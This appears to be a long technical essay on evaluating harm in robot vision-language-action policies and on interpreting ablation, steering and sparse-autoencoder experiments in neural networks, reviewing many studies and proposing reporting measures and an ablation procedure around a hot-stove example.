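The collision rule can change how useful a safety method appears. Pham and colleagues added a guard that stops risky forward steps and turns the robot towards free space. Under blocking, the guard raised five agents' success rates by 6.9–29.3 percentage points. Under sliding, it made no clear difference to the success rates of the four agents tested, but more of their successes were free of contact.

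### Low harm because the robot fails

In the household scenes, Qwen3-VL-235B has the lowest harm rate in the table above because it failed at 93.8% of the tasks. OpenVLA, an early VLA, caused harm in only 1.1% of hazardous episodes, but it completed none of the control scenes. Chang and colleagues then trained three VLAs further on harmless tasks with similar objects and movements. All three completed more control scenes and also did more harm:

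| VLA | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |

A safeguard can reduce harm merely by keeping the robot from finishing its task. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot on tasks near a stove or candle, where the robot incurs a cost for each step that its gripper or an object is too close to the hazard. They added a barrier that steered the robot away. Success stayed at 48% on one task but fell from 48% to 8% on another, where the cost fell only because the robot rarely finished. Cui and colleagues had decided in advance that the barrier must pass on both tasks, so they did not use it for training.

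Their results on another set of tasks show how badly a cost score can mislead. A shield that corrects movements near obstacles cut the benchmark's official cost for picking up an onion from 16.33 to 0.27, but it also cut success from 81.3% to 1.3%. Cui and colleagues attribute only 0.07 of the original cost to the robot's behaviour and the rest to the starting state. The second attribution is doubtful, because a cost due to the starting state should not depend on success, yet across the tasks at this level this part comes to about 20 per successful run and almost nothing where the robot never succeeds. A policy can therefore reduce this part of the cost by failing, whatever its source.

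Failed runs can be less safe than successful ones. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found that weaker models failed more dangerously. These results probably differ from those in the household scenes because the benchmarks measure different kinds of harm. In those scenes, completing the task causes the harm, so an incompetent robot seldom causes it. Knocking things over is a side effect, which a clumsy robot can do without completing the task.

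### Hazards at the starting position

A second problem with the stove and candle tasks is that the object starts inside the cost zone in 42 to 50 of each task's 50 starting states. Several of the destinations are inside it too. A robot that does nothing therefore usually incurs a cost at every step. A robot that does the task often has to reach into the zone, which is why a barrier that pushes it away from the hazard conflicts with the task.

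Running the test with an idle robot reveals this kind of problem. When Chang and colleagues did this with the simulator's default friction, a bottle rolled 26 cm by itself and the test recorded harm in six scenes. After they corrected the friction, it recorded no harm in any of their 103 scenes.

### What to report

No single figure covers all of these cases, so a report on a robot policy should give at least five:

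| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Completed runs ÷ all runs | Treating an incompetent policy as safe |
| Harm | Harmful runs ÷ all runs | Ignoring the harm done in failed runs |
| Harm given success | Harmful successes ÷ all successes | Assuming that a completed task was done safely |
| Severity | Average size of the worst violation in each run | Treating a light touch like a hard blow |
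| Harm of a policy that does nothing | Harmful runs ÷ all runs, with the robot idle | Blaming the policy for harm already in the scene |

The limits and the collision rule belong beside these figures, since changing either can alter them substantially.

Two of the kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested show why the first two measures need to be read together. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 succeeded in 43.1% of runs and broke a rule in 48.0%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% and broke a rule in 49.9%. They were about equally harmful per run, with severity scores of 0.255 and 0.233, and harm given success was about 46% for both. But if an operator repeated failed tasks until 100 had succeeded, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 would produce about 111 unsafe runs and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 about 61.

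## Why removing a component is easier to interpret in a small agent

Engineers usually ablate, or disable, one component of a robot's network at a time to find which part to repair, because they can't tell this from a safety benchmark's count of harmful movements. The result is often easy to explain in a small agent whose designer built and named every part. It is harder to explain in a large trained network, where nobody assigned functions to the parts, several parts may do the same thing, and disabling one can disturb the others.

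### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything else. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, turn both into scores. With M as the average performance on the behaviour:

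necessity = 1 − M(component disabled) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything else disabled) / M(intact)

In Han's spiking agent, for example, the stored episodes have a necessity score of only 0.04. Once they are removed, the risk predictor's necessity score is 1. Each score depends on which other components are working when it is measured.

A component can have a high necessity score without being specific to harm avoidance. Removing a robot's camera stops it from avoiding the stove, but also from finding the door. Barez and colleagues also measure specificity, which is the effect of a removal on the behaviour of interest divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If a removal cuts hazard avoidance by 60 points and door-finding by 10, its specificity is 60/70, or 0.86. If it cuts both by 60, its specificity is 0.5.

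If removing a component impairs hazard avoidance but not door-finding, the reason may only be that avoidance is the harder task, so any damage affects it first. Two ablations can rule this out if one impairs avoidance but not door-finding and the other does the reverse, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing every removal with the removal of random components of the same size.

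### Built switches and unlabelled parts

Han's ablations switch off modules that Han wrote and named, so researchers know in advance which function is missing. In a trained network, they must first choose what counts as a component, which could be a whole layer, a single neuron or a pattern spread over many neurons, and then work out what it does. After an ablation, they might find that performance falls by 12 points without neuron 4,071 and still not know why.

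The timing of the removal also matters. In some of Han's experimental arms, agents lacked slow updates from the start, which tests whether an agent can learn the behaviour without them. Removing part of a trained network tests whether that network relies on the part. The two tests can give different results, because a network that never had the part may learn to do the task another way.

### Two safeguards and one stove

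Suppose a robot has a camera program that recognises hot stoves and a heat sensor in its gripper. In one design, an alarm from either is enough to stop the arm. In another, the arm stops only if both raise an alarm. The last column below is a more realistic version of the either-one design, in which each safeguard independently misses one hot stove in ten. The figures show how often the robot touches a hot stove in its path:

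| Removed | Either suffices | Both needed | Either suffices, each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Camera program | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Heat sensor | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interaction (points) | +100 | −100 | +81 |

When either of two safeguards is enough to prevent harm, removing one changes nothing, so each looks useless when tested alone. An engineer who discarded both on that evidence would have a robot that no longer avoids hot stoves. If the robot instead needs both safeguards, removing either one eliminates the avoidance, so each appears responsible for all of it and the two effects add up to 200%.

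Removing both components distinguishes these cases. The interaction is the harm with both removed, minus the harm with each removed alone, plus the harm with neither removed. A large positive value means that each component compensates for the loss of the other, and a negative value means that they depend on each other. It is zero if their effects add up.

In Han's experiments, stored episodes covered for a damaged gate until Han cleared them.

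### The number of tests

An agent with 10 components has 45 pairs and only 1,024 possible combinations of removals, so an experimenter can test them all. A network with 10,000 components has 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons, which form more than 100 billion pairs.

Removing components one at a time, and then testing combinations of only those that matter individually, would miss two components that compensate for each other, because removing either one alone has no measured effect.

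False alarms also multiply. If no pair had any effect, tests at the usual 5% level would still flag about two of the 45 pairs and 2.5 million of the 50 million. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a simple correction, which is to divide the allowed error rate by the number of tests. For a score between 0 and 1, the number of runs needed to estimate one effect to within ε, with error probability δ, is

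n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε at 0.05 and a total error probability of 5%, the 45 pairs need about 1,500 runs each, or 67,000 in total. The 50 million pairs need about 4,300 runs each, only three times as many, but 214 billion in total. Asiaee also tested a more efficient statistical method that needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs. With that method, the 50 million pairs would still need at least 7 billion runs.

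### What goes in place of the removed part

When researchers remove a neuron from a network, they have to replace its output with another value, because later layers take that output as input. Three common replacements are zero (zero ablation), the neuron's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), and its output from a run on a different input (resample ablation).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let *a* be the neuron's normal value in the current situation, *a*′ its value in a matched situation where the opposite is true, and *m* the midpoint between them. Replacing the neuron's output with *v* gives a dose of

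λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 when the stove is hot and 1 when it is cold:

| Replacement | Value | Dose, stove hot | Dose, stove cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied from a run with a hot stove | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Copied from a run with a cold stove | 1 | −1 | +1 |

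Setting this neuron to zero sends the rest of the network a stronger "cold" signal than any cold stove produced in training, rather than removing the information. That signal is wrong when the stove is hot, and correct but exaggerated when it is cold. The ablation could therefore hurt performance in the first case and improve it in the second, and might appear to have no effect on average.

Mean ablation works well here only because the two values are far apart and centred on the mean. In a dim kitchen, the neuron might output 2.6 for hot and 2.4 for cold. Replacing either with 2 would give a dose of −5 for the hot stove. Resample ablation uses values that do occur, but it can leave a hot stove's value unchanged, as the table shows. It can also create combinations that never occur, such as other neurons registering steam while this one registers a cold stove.

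How well an explanation of a network holds up can depend on the strength of the intervention used to test it. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped unit values between images and checked whether the full and simplified networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

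### Networks that play games

Small game-playing networks fall between hand-built agents and language models. Training produces their parts, as it does in a language model, but a researcher can still compare every internal signal with the state of the board.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They found eleven channels, or grids of internal values, that track where the cheese is, and could partly control where the mouse went by editing them. They describe the network's representation of its goal as redundant and spread out, so even a maze solver has components that can substitute for one another.

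In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck, as in the 2017 gridworld level with the box. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read a Sokoban network's plans, square by square, from its internal activity. They could steer the agent into following a different plan by adding the pattern for that plan to the network's activity.

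Both sets of edits change information instead of removing it, so they show that a representation can direct behaviour, but not that the agent would fail without it. The board makes this evidence convincing because researchers can predict which squares the agent will visit and then check whether it does.

### Later layers that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes a well-known problem with removing components from language models. The researchers studied a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to compute a score for every possible next word. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output with the output it had produced on other prompts.

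Researchers measured the importance of a layer in a language model both by its direct contribution to the top word's score and by how much that score fell when they removed the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the contribution, since removing a layer can also break later ones, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

When the researchers removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), later layers changed in response. Another attention layer contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that contributed 10 points would seem to contribute only 3.

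Researchers studying GPT-2 had earlier found similar backup components and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables units. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so backup components must have at least one other cause.

### Spare parts and brakes

Ahmad and colleagues propose that much of this compensation isn't a response at all. Suppose a component adds 10 points to a score, and removing it lowers the score by only 3. There are two simple explanations:

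| Explanation | Score when intact | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A spare switches on | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| A brake lets go | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The score falls by the same amount in both cases, but the conclusions differ. If the second component is a spare, the intact network gets all 10 points from the first component but could get most of them elsewhere. If the second component is a brake, the first adds only 3 points on balance. Removing the second component alone can help to tell the cases apart, because the score stays at 10 if it was a spare and rises from 3 to 10 if it was a brake. Gradually weakening the first component is a better test, because a brake should ease off in proportion, while a spare should do nothing until the first component's signal is weak enough and then switch on.

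Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons while measuring the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly; 52 of these units counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the results at three intervention strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well.

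This is good evidence for brakes in these models, but the study covers one task, with the answer read from a single word. The researchers also chose units whose outputs were associated with words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of brakes to reinforcers may not hold elsewhere. On a separate task in GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads (subunits of attention layers) they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were brakes. They didn't retest the Chinchilla model.

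In the models with two main neurons, weakening both affected more of the later units than weakening either one alone. At low doses, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### Circuits at different sizes

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the circuit that Chinchilla uses to pick the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in earlier circuit studies. The standard methods still identified a small set of important attention heads and layers, but the researchers had less success explaining what the heads do. Their explanation fit ordinary answer labels but was only partly right for random ones.

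The most studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Asiaee tested versions of this circuit in GPT-2 Small by scrambling the input and restoring only the circuit's normal activity. Restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the original performance, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. Three heads are almost enough to restore the behaviour, but this test can't show whether the model needs them, since other heads might take over if they were removed.

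Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the same task to test whether a small model can stand in for a large one. They altered parts of each model outside its known circuit and checked whether they could tell the altered models apart by their internal activity. Agreement was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B appear to use the same method despite differing in size by a factor of about 17, while GPT-2 Small, which is close in size to Pythia-160M, uses a different one.

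On this task, a model's family mattered more than its size. But Sun and Toneva cite earlier work showing that larger models need more components to carry out the same method. An explanation can therefore transfer to a larger model even if the result of a single ablation does not, because removing one of many components may have less effect.

### Neurons with one main job

Several results from 2026 challenge the view, held for years by many researchers, that individual neurons in large networks are unreadable because each one responds to several unrelated things. That view led them to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), second networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.

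In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. By this estimate, about 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job.

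Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose ten neurons each add one unit to a robot's warning about a stove, and the robot keeps away as long as the total is at least 6. Removing any four neurons still leaves 6, so the robot's behavior changes only when a fifth is removed. Each neuron's label accurately describes what it adds, but ablating any one neuron gives a necessity score of zero because the other nine are enough to keep the robot away.

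A behaviour can also disappear while the knowledge behind it remains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make language models forget hazardous information, and most appeared to hide it instead. Likewise, a robot that stops doing something after an ablation may not have lost the ability.

### The pessimistic and optimistic readings

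On the pessimistic reading, removing a component keeps getting harder to interpret as models grow, however readable their parts become. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each word or piece of a word to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. That gives about 400 times as many pairs in which one neuron could make up for the removal of the other.

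Known circuits are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient. The unexplained part could include the rare cases that matter most for harm avoidance. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of what happens inside the leading models that researchers understand at under 0.01%.

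In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards more immediate safety uses. This suggests that engineers will have to work with partial explanations for some time. It isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible, since the update gives the growing need for safety work as a reason for the change.

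On an optimistic view, researchers don't need to test all 50 million pairs. If readable labels narrow 10,000 neurons to ten that concern stoves, there are 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations to try, as in the small agent. The network's weights can narrow the search further. Ahmad and colleagues compared a neuron's output weights with the input weights of later units, without running the model, and could predict fairly well which units would respond most strongly (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models).

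This works only if the labels find all the relevant neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so a search of such descriptions would miss the neuron. Labels should therefore cover what a neuron adds as well as what activates it.

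I find the optimistic reading more useful as a plan than as a forecast.

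## What ablation shows in large robot policies

Readable labels may help researchers find the parts of a network that respond to hazards, but the researchers still have to disable those parts while the robot is acting. Several groups ran ablation experiments on VLAs in 2025 and 2026. They mostly measured whether the robot finished its task, not whether it did harm, so their results are more useful as a guide to running an ablation than as evidence about harm avoidance.

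### Zeroing whole layers

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, carried out the largest of these studies, with more than 420,000 runs of six models ranging from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. In one test they set a layer's output to zero and let the robot attempt LIBERO's tabletop tasks. The results for two of the models were:

| Group of tasks | X-VLA intact | X-VLA, any one layer zeroed | SmolVLA intact | SmolVLA, one layer zeroed (average) |
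|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | 98.8% | 0% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Different objects | 98.8% | 0% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Different positions | 95.6% | 0% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Long tasks | 87.6% | 0% | 41.2% | 19.2% |

SmolVLA looks far more robust than X-VLA, but Grant and colleagues removed much less from it. In X-VLA they zeroed the running total that passes from layer to layer, which also erased the contributions of all the earlier layers. SmolVLA's software made that difficult, so they zeroed only what one part of the layer adds to the total. They describe the X-VLA figures as upper bounds on each layer's importance.

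Neither result shows what any layer does. All 24 of X-VLA's layers get a necessity score of 1, so the score cannot distinguish a layer that recognises a mug from one that passes information along. The small drops in SmolVLA may mean that the layer does little, that other layers compensate for it, or that the part that remained was enough.

### Replaying one task's activity during another

Grant and colleagues' main experiment replaces a layer's activity with activity from a different task. They call this activation injection, and it has four steps:

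1. The robot completes task A while software records the activity of certain layers at every step.
2. The robot starts task B in another scene.
3. At each step, the software overwrites the activity of those layers with the recording from the same step of task A. The rest of the network runs as usual.
4. The researchers check whether the robot's movements are closer in direction to an ordinary run of task A or of task B.

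When recorded activity replaced the normal activity in two layers of π0.5's action expert, the part of the network that produces movements, the robot followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. In a comparison of the shapes of whole paths, 87.0% of 338 runs were closer to task A than to task B. Random activity of the same strength produced movements like task A's about half of the time, as expected by chance, so the effect depended on the content of the recording.

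They repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the gripper still went to the recorded position and released there. If a different block was there, the gripper picked it up, and otherwise it closed on nothing.

The injection results do not establish Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates rather than an idea of the task that it can apply to a new scene. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Only a final conversion into movements follows those layers, so the camera image can no longer influence what the robot does. The researchers confirm in the appendix that the injected network outputs exactly the recorded movement if it also starts from the same random noise, as it did in the tests on the real arm. A robot replaying a recording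 will miss an object that has moved, however well it normally sees. Without injection, the same arm reached for the object in its new place.

Unaltered policies provide better evidence. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found that π0.5 failed one task from all 25 starting arrangements in a consecutive set, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring sets.

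The same weakness could affect a learned avoidance response. Suppose a robot learned from its recordings to curve around the spot where the stove stood. It would pass every test with the stove in that spot but could burn something once the stove moved, much as the 2017 agents failed when the bridge over the lava moved by one square. Ablation alone would not reveal the problem, because removing the part of the network that produces the curve would still increase harm, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that this part detects stoves. The experimenter can check by moving the stove to see whether the curve moves with it, then taking the stove away to see whether the robot still curves around the empty spot.

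A network can also contain information that hardly affects the robot's behaviour. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from activity in the late layers with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Finding a signal for "hot stove" inside a policy would therefore not show that the robot acts on it.

### Why reconstruction error is a poor guide

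Many studies use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features they can edit. An SAE copies a layer's activity imperfectly, so researchers first need to know whether the robot still works with the copy in place. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced the activity of one layer with the SAE's copy and made no other change:

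| Policy and layer | Variance explained by the copy | Success with original activity | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 image and language network, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (the last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The most accurate copy in the table stopped the robot from completing any task, but the least accurate one did not measurably hurt its performance. π0.5 succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer Jin and colleagues tested.

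Explained variance is

1 − (squared error of the copy) / (total variance of the activity)

This measure gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what matters for the task. Suppose a layer's activity has a total variance of 2,000, of which 1 comes from the difference between hot and cold stoves. A copy that lost only this distinction would still explain 99.95% of the variance.

How a policy produces movements also matters. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven symbols, each with 256 possible values. A small error can change a symbol, which affects the symbols after it and then the next camera image. In most failed runs, the arm almost stopped moving. The image then stayed the same, so the arm remained stuck. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which small errors seem to disrupt less.

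However, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when Grant and colleagues used an SAE that averaged activity over the 50 time steps of a planned movement. The SAE explained more than 95% of the variance in that average, but averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and letting go of it.

Only closed-loop runs can show whether such errors grow or fade as the robot acts. Those runs also need a measure of harm, because a robot can succeed at its task while taking a different path. In one set of OpenVLA runs, Jin and colleagues compared pairs in which the robot succeeded both with and without an edit. Removing a feature linked to key moments in the task shifted the gripper's path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for a random feature. A shift of 4 cm could matter next to a hot stove, though it may not on an empty table.

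### Removing single features

To choose features, Jin and colleagues looked for key moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release. They selected SAE features whose activity changed at those moments, then set them to zero one at a time for the whole run. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The ranges below cover four layers:

| Part of the policy | Intact | Selected feature removed | Random feature removed |
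|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 image and language network | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

The selected features of the action expert appear to be essential, but zeroing them may do more damage than zeroing random features partly because it is a larger edit. A random feature may have contributed little to begin with. Jin and colleagues checked this in a separate test at the last layer of the action expert. Reducing a selected feature to 60% of its value cut success from 99.0% to 77.0%, while changing the activity by the same amount in a random direction cut it to 89.0%. Nearly half of the damage could therefore come from the size of the edit. In OpenVLA, none of the size-matched edits had a clear effect.

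The features were not specific to one task either. Jin and colleagues selected features by their activity in one task, then suppressed them in that task and in another. Success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other for OpenVLA, and by 24.0 and 26.9 points for π0.5. These results score 0.51 and 0.47 on the specificity scale of Barez and colleagues, where 0.5 means that a removal affects both tasks equally. The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

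In π0.5's image and language network, removing any single feature had almost no effect on success, but removing 16 active features at once from the first layer cut success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%. Across all four groups, success fell by an average of about 46 points. Removing a single random feature from that layer lowered success by about 0.7 points, so removing 16 would lower it by about 11 if the effects added up. The comparison is rough because the two tests sampled features differently, but it suggests that features can compensate for one another, although the network may also just tolerate a limited amount of damage.

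The length of the removal also matters. In 12 tasks that π0.5 normally completed, removing a selected feature for the whole run cut the success rate to 16.7%. Removing it for only 30 steps cut the rate to 58–71%, depending on when the removal happened. A long removal may do more damage partly because the robot drifts into situations it has rarely seen.

Jin and colleagues then tried weaker edits on a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. They avoided stronger edits because these had made the simulated arm unstable, and an unstable real arm could injure someone nearby. At the last layer of the action expert, suppressing the features more strongly left the gripper further from the correct chips. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The edits affected the real robot's behaviour but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

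### What steering has changed

Steering strengthens or redirects a signal instead of removing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "low" and held their activity at a fixed value. On a real arm, fixing the "low" neurons made the robot carry a toy closer to the table, but fixing the "high" or "fast" neurons had little effect. Fixing the "slow" neurons slowed the planned movements, but the arm carried out only the unedited policy's plans in that test, so the effect was not tested in a closed loop. When Jin and colleagues tried the method with colour words, it did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips.

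Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the smallest edit that brings a quantity within a limit. They estimate the quantity from a layer's average activity *x* as w·x + b, with *w* and *b* learned from labelled runs. If the estimate exceeds the limit, they add

u = (limit − estimate) · w / ‖w‖²

to the activity, which brings the estimate exactly to the limit. For example, if the robot is on course to lift an object 14 cm and the limit is 10 cm, the edit lowers the estimate by 4 cm. If the estimate is already within the limit, they change nothing.

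The method guarantees the estimate, but Buurmeijer and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety. On a real arm, it raised the share of runs in which π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle, without dipping a finger into the coffee, from 14% to 74%. With the method, the robot also chose a banana over a metal fork for a blender in 50 of 50 runs, up from 52%, and a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven in 50 of 50, up from 48%. With only 50 runs per task, the true rate of unsafe choices in either of these two tasks could still be as high as 6%. The method also requires someone to label the unsafe choice beforehand.

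In a controlled edit, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to an early layer of its image and language network. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 139 for the real instruction. The edit restores a goal the policy can already pursue, and they did not test it against a conflicting instruction.

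*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) treats small groups of values as single features. When the instruction named one object, edits to these features made the robot put a different object in a basket in 93.3% of 60 trials. Edits to ordinary SAE features did so in 75.0%. The researchers also edited where the network represented an object to be, but they tested those edits only on planned movements.

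The same study comes close to removing a protective response. One feature of π0.5 becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find the training segments that contained such recoveries, then retrained the policy without learning from them. This affected only 1.38% of the training data. To test the result, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average was 12.9 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the original policy and 4.3 after leaving out random segments. (Elsewhere the paper gives the change as 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, based on fewer trials.)

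In ordinary trials, the retrained robot succeeded every time, and the original succeeded in 90%. These trials alone would not have revealed the loss, just as Han's damaged agents looked normal until Han cleared their memory. A test of harm avoidance therefore needs staged hazards. But leaving out training data does not identify which part of the trained network produces the behaviour.

### No one has removed a learned hazard response

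No published study appears to have disabled a part of a VLA that is specifically responsible for avoiding hazards. The closest experiments remove safeguards that engineers added to a policy.

*CoFreeVLA* (2026) adds a gate that blocks movements likely to cause a collision between a robot's two arms. The gate alone reduced collisions but left a blocked robot with no way to continue, and adding a recovery step reduced collisions further and raised task success. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), an external shield cut the collision rate in simulation from 65.62% to 27.27%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. Like Han's, these ablations are easy to interpret because the designers already knew what each component was for. They measure how much the safeguard contributes but don't measure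 what the policy has learned about hazards.

*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) finds directions in a VLA's internal activity that correspond to safe and harmful concepts, and uses them to control the policy as it runs. This too adds a safeguard, and a direction that is useful for blocking harm may not be one the policy was already using to avoid it.

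Some policies may have little harm avoidance for ablation to remove. Pham and colleagues tested whether navigation agents' outputs could predict collisions. They measured how often a step leading to a collision got a higher risk score than a safe step, so guessing would score 0.5. Signals from the agents' outputs scored between 0.30 and 0.67, while depth measurements scored 0.76–0.83. The agents may have had more information about collisions internally, but little of it showed in their choices.

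### A procedure for ablating a robot policy

An experimenter who wants to repeat a small-world ablation in a VLA could proceed as follows, again with a robot near a hot stove:

1. **Confirm that the robot avoids the hazard.** Run the intact policy in 200 simulated kitchens with a visibly hot stove near its path, then with the stove moved, then with no stove. The robot's path should change with the stove. The policy must also be able to do the task. In the stove and candle tests of Cui and colleagues, success was 5% or lower in half of the 20 combinations of policy and task, which leaves little to ablate.
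2. **Choose candidates.** Compare the network's activity in pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the stove is hot, and keep these scenes out of the final test. If the candidates are SAE features, train more than one SAE. When Jin and colleagues trained theirs with different seeds, at most two of the top five features matched between any two.
3. **Remove each candidate in steps.** Move its value from the one it has with a hot stove towards the one it has in the matching scene with a cold stove. If the candidate is an SAE feature, add only the resulting change to the layer's activity, so that anything the SAE fails to copy stays in place. Intermediate doses matter because general damage can appear early. When Grant and colleagues injected task A's activity at a quarter of full strength, π0.5 followed task A in only 4 of 35 runs, but its success at task B had already fallen from 97% to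 54%.
4. **Make matched random removals.** Push the same layer's activity equally far, at the same moments, in at least 20 random directions.
5. **Remove candidates in pairs.** Include those that had no effect alone, and compare the results with random pairs of the same size.
6. **Report harm and task success together.** Do this for scenes with and without the stove, and include the harm in failed runs.

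The invented results below show how to read such a test:

| Removed | Harm, hot stove | Success, hot stove | Success, no stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 85% | 90% |
| A | 8% | 84% | 90% |
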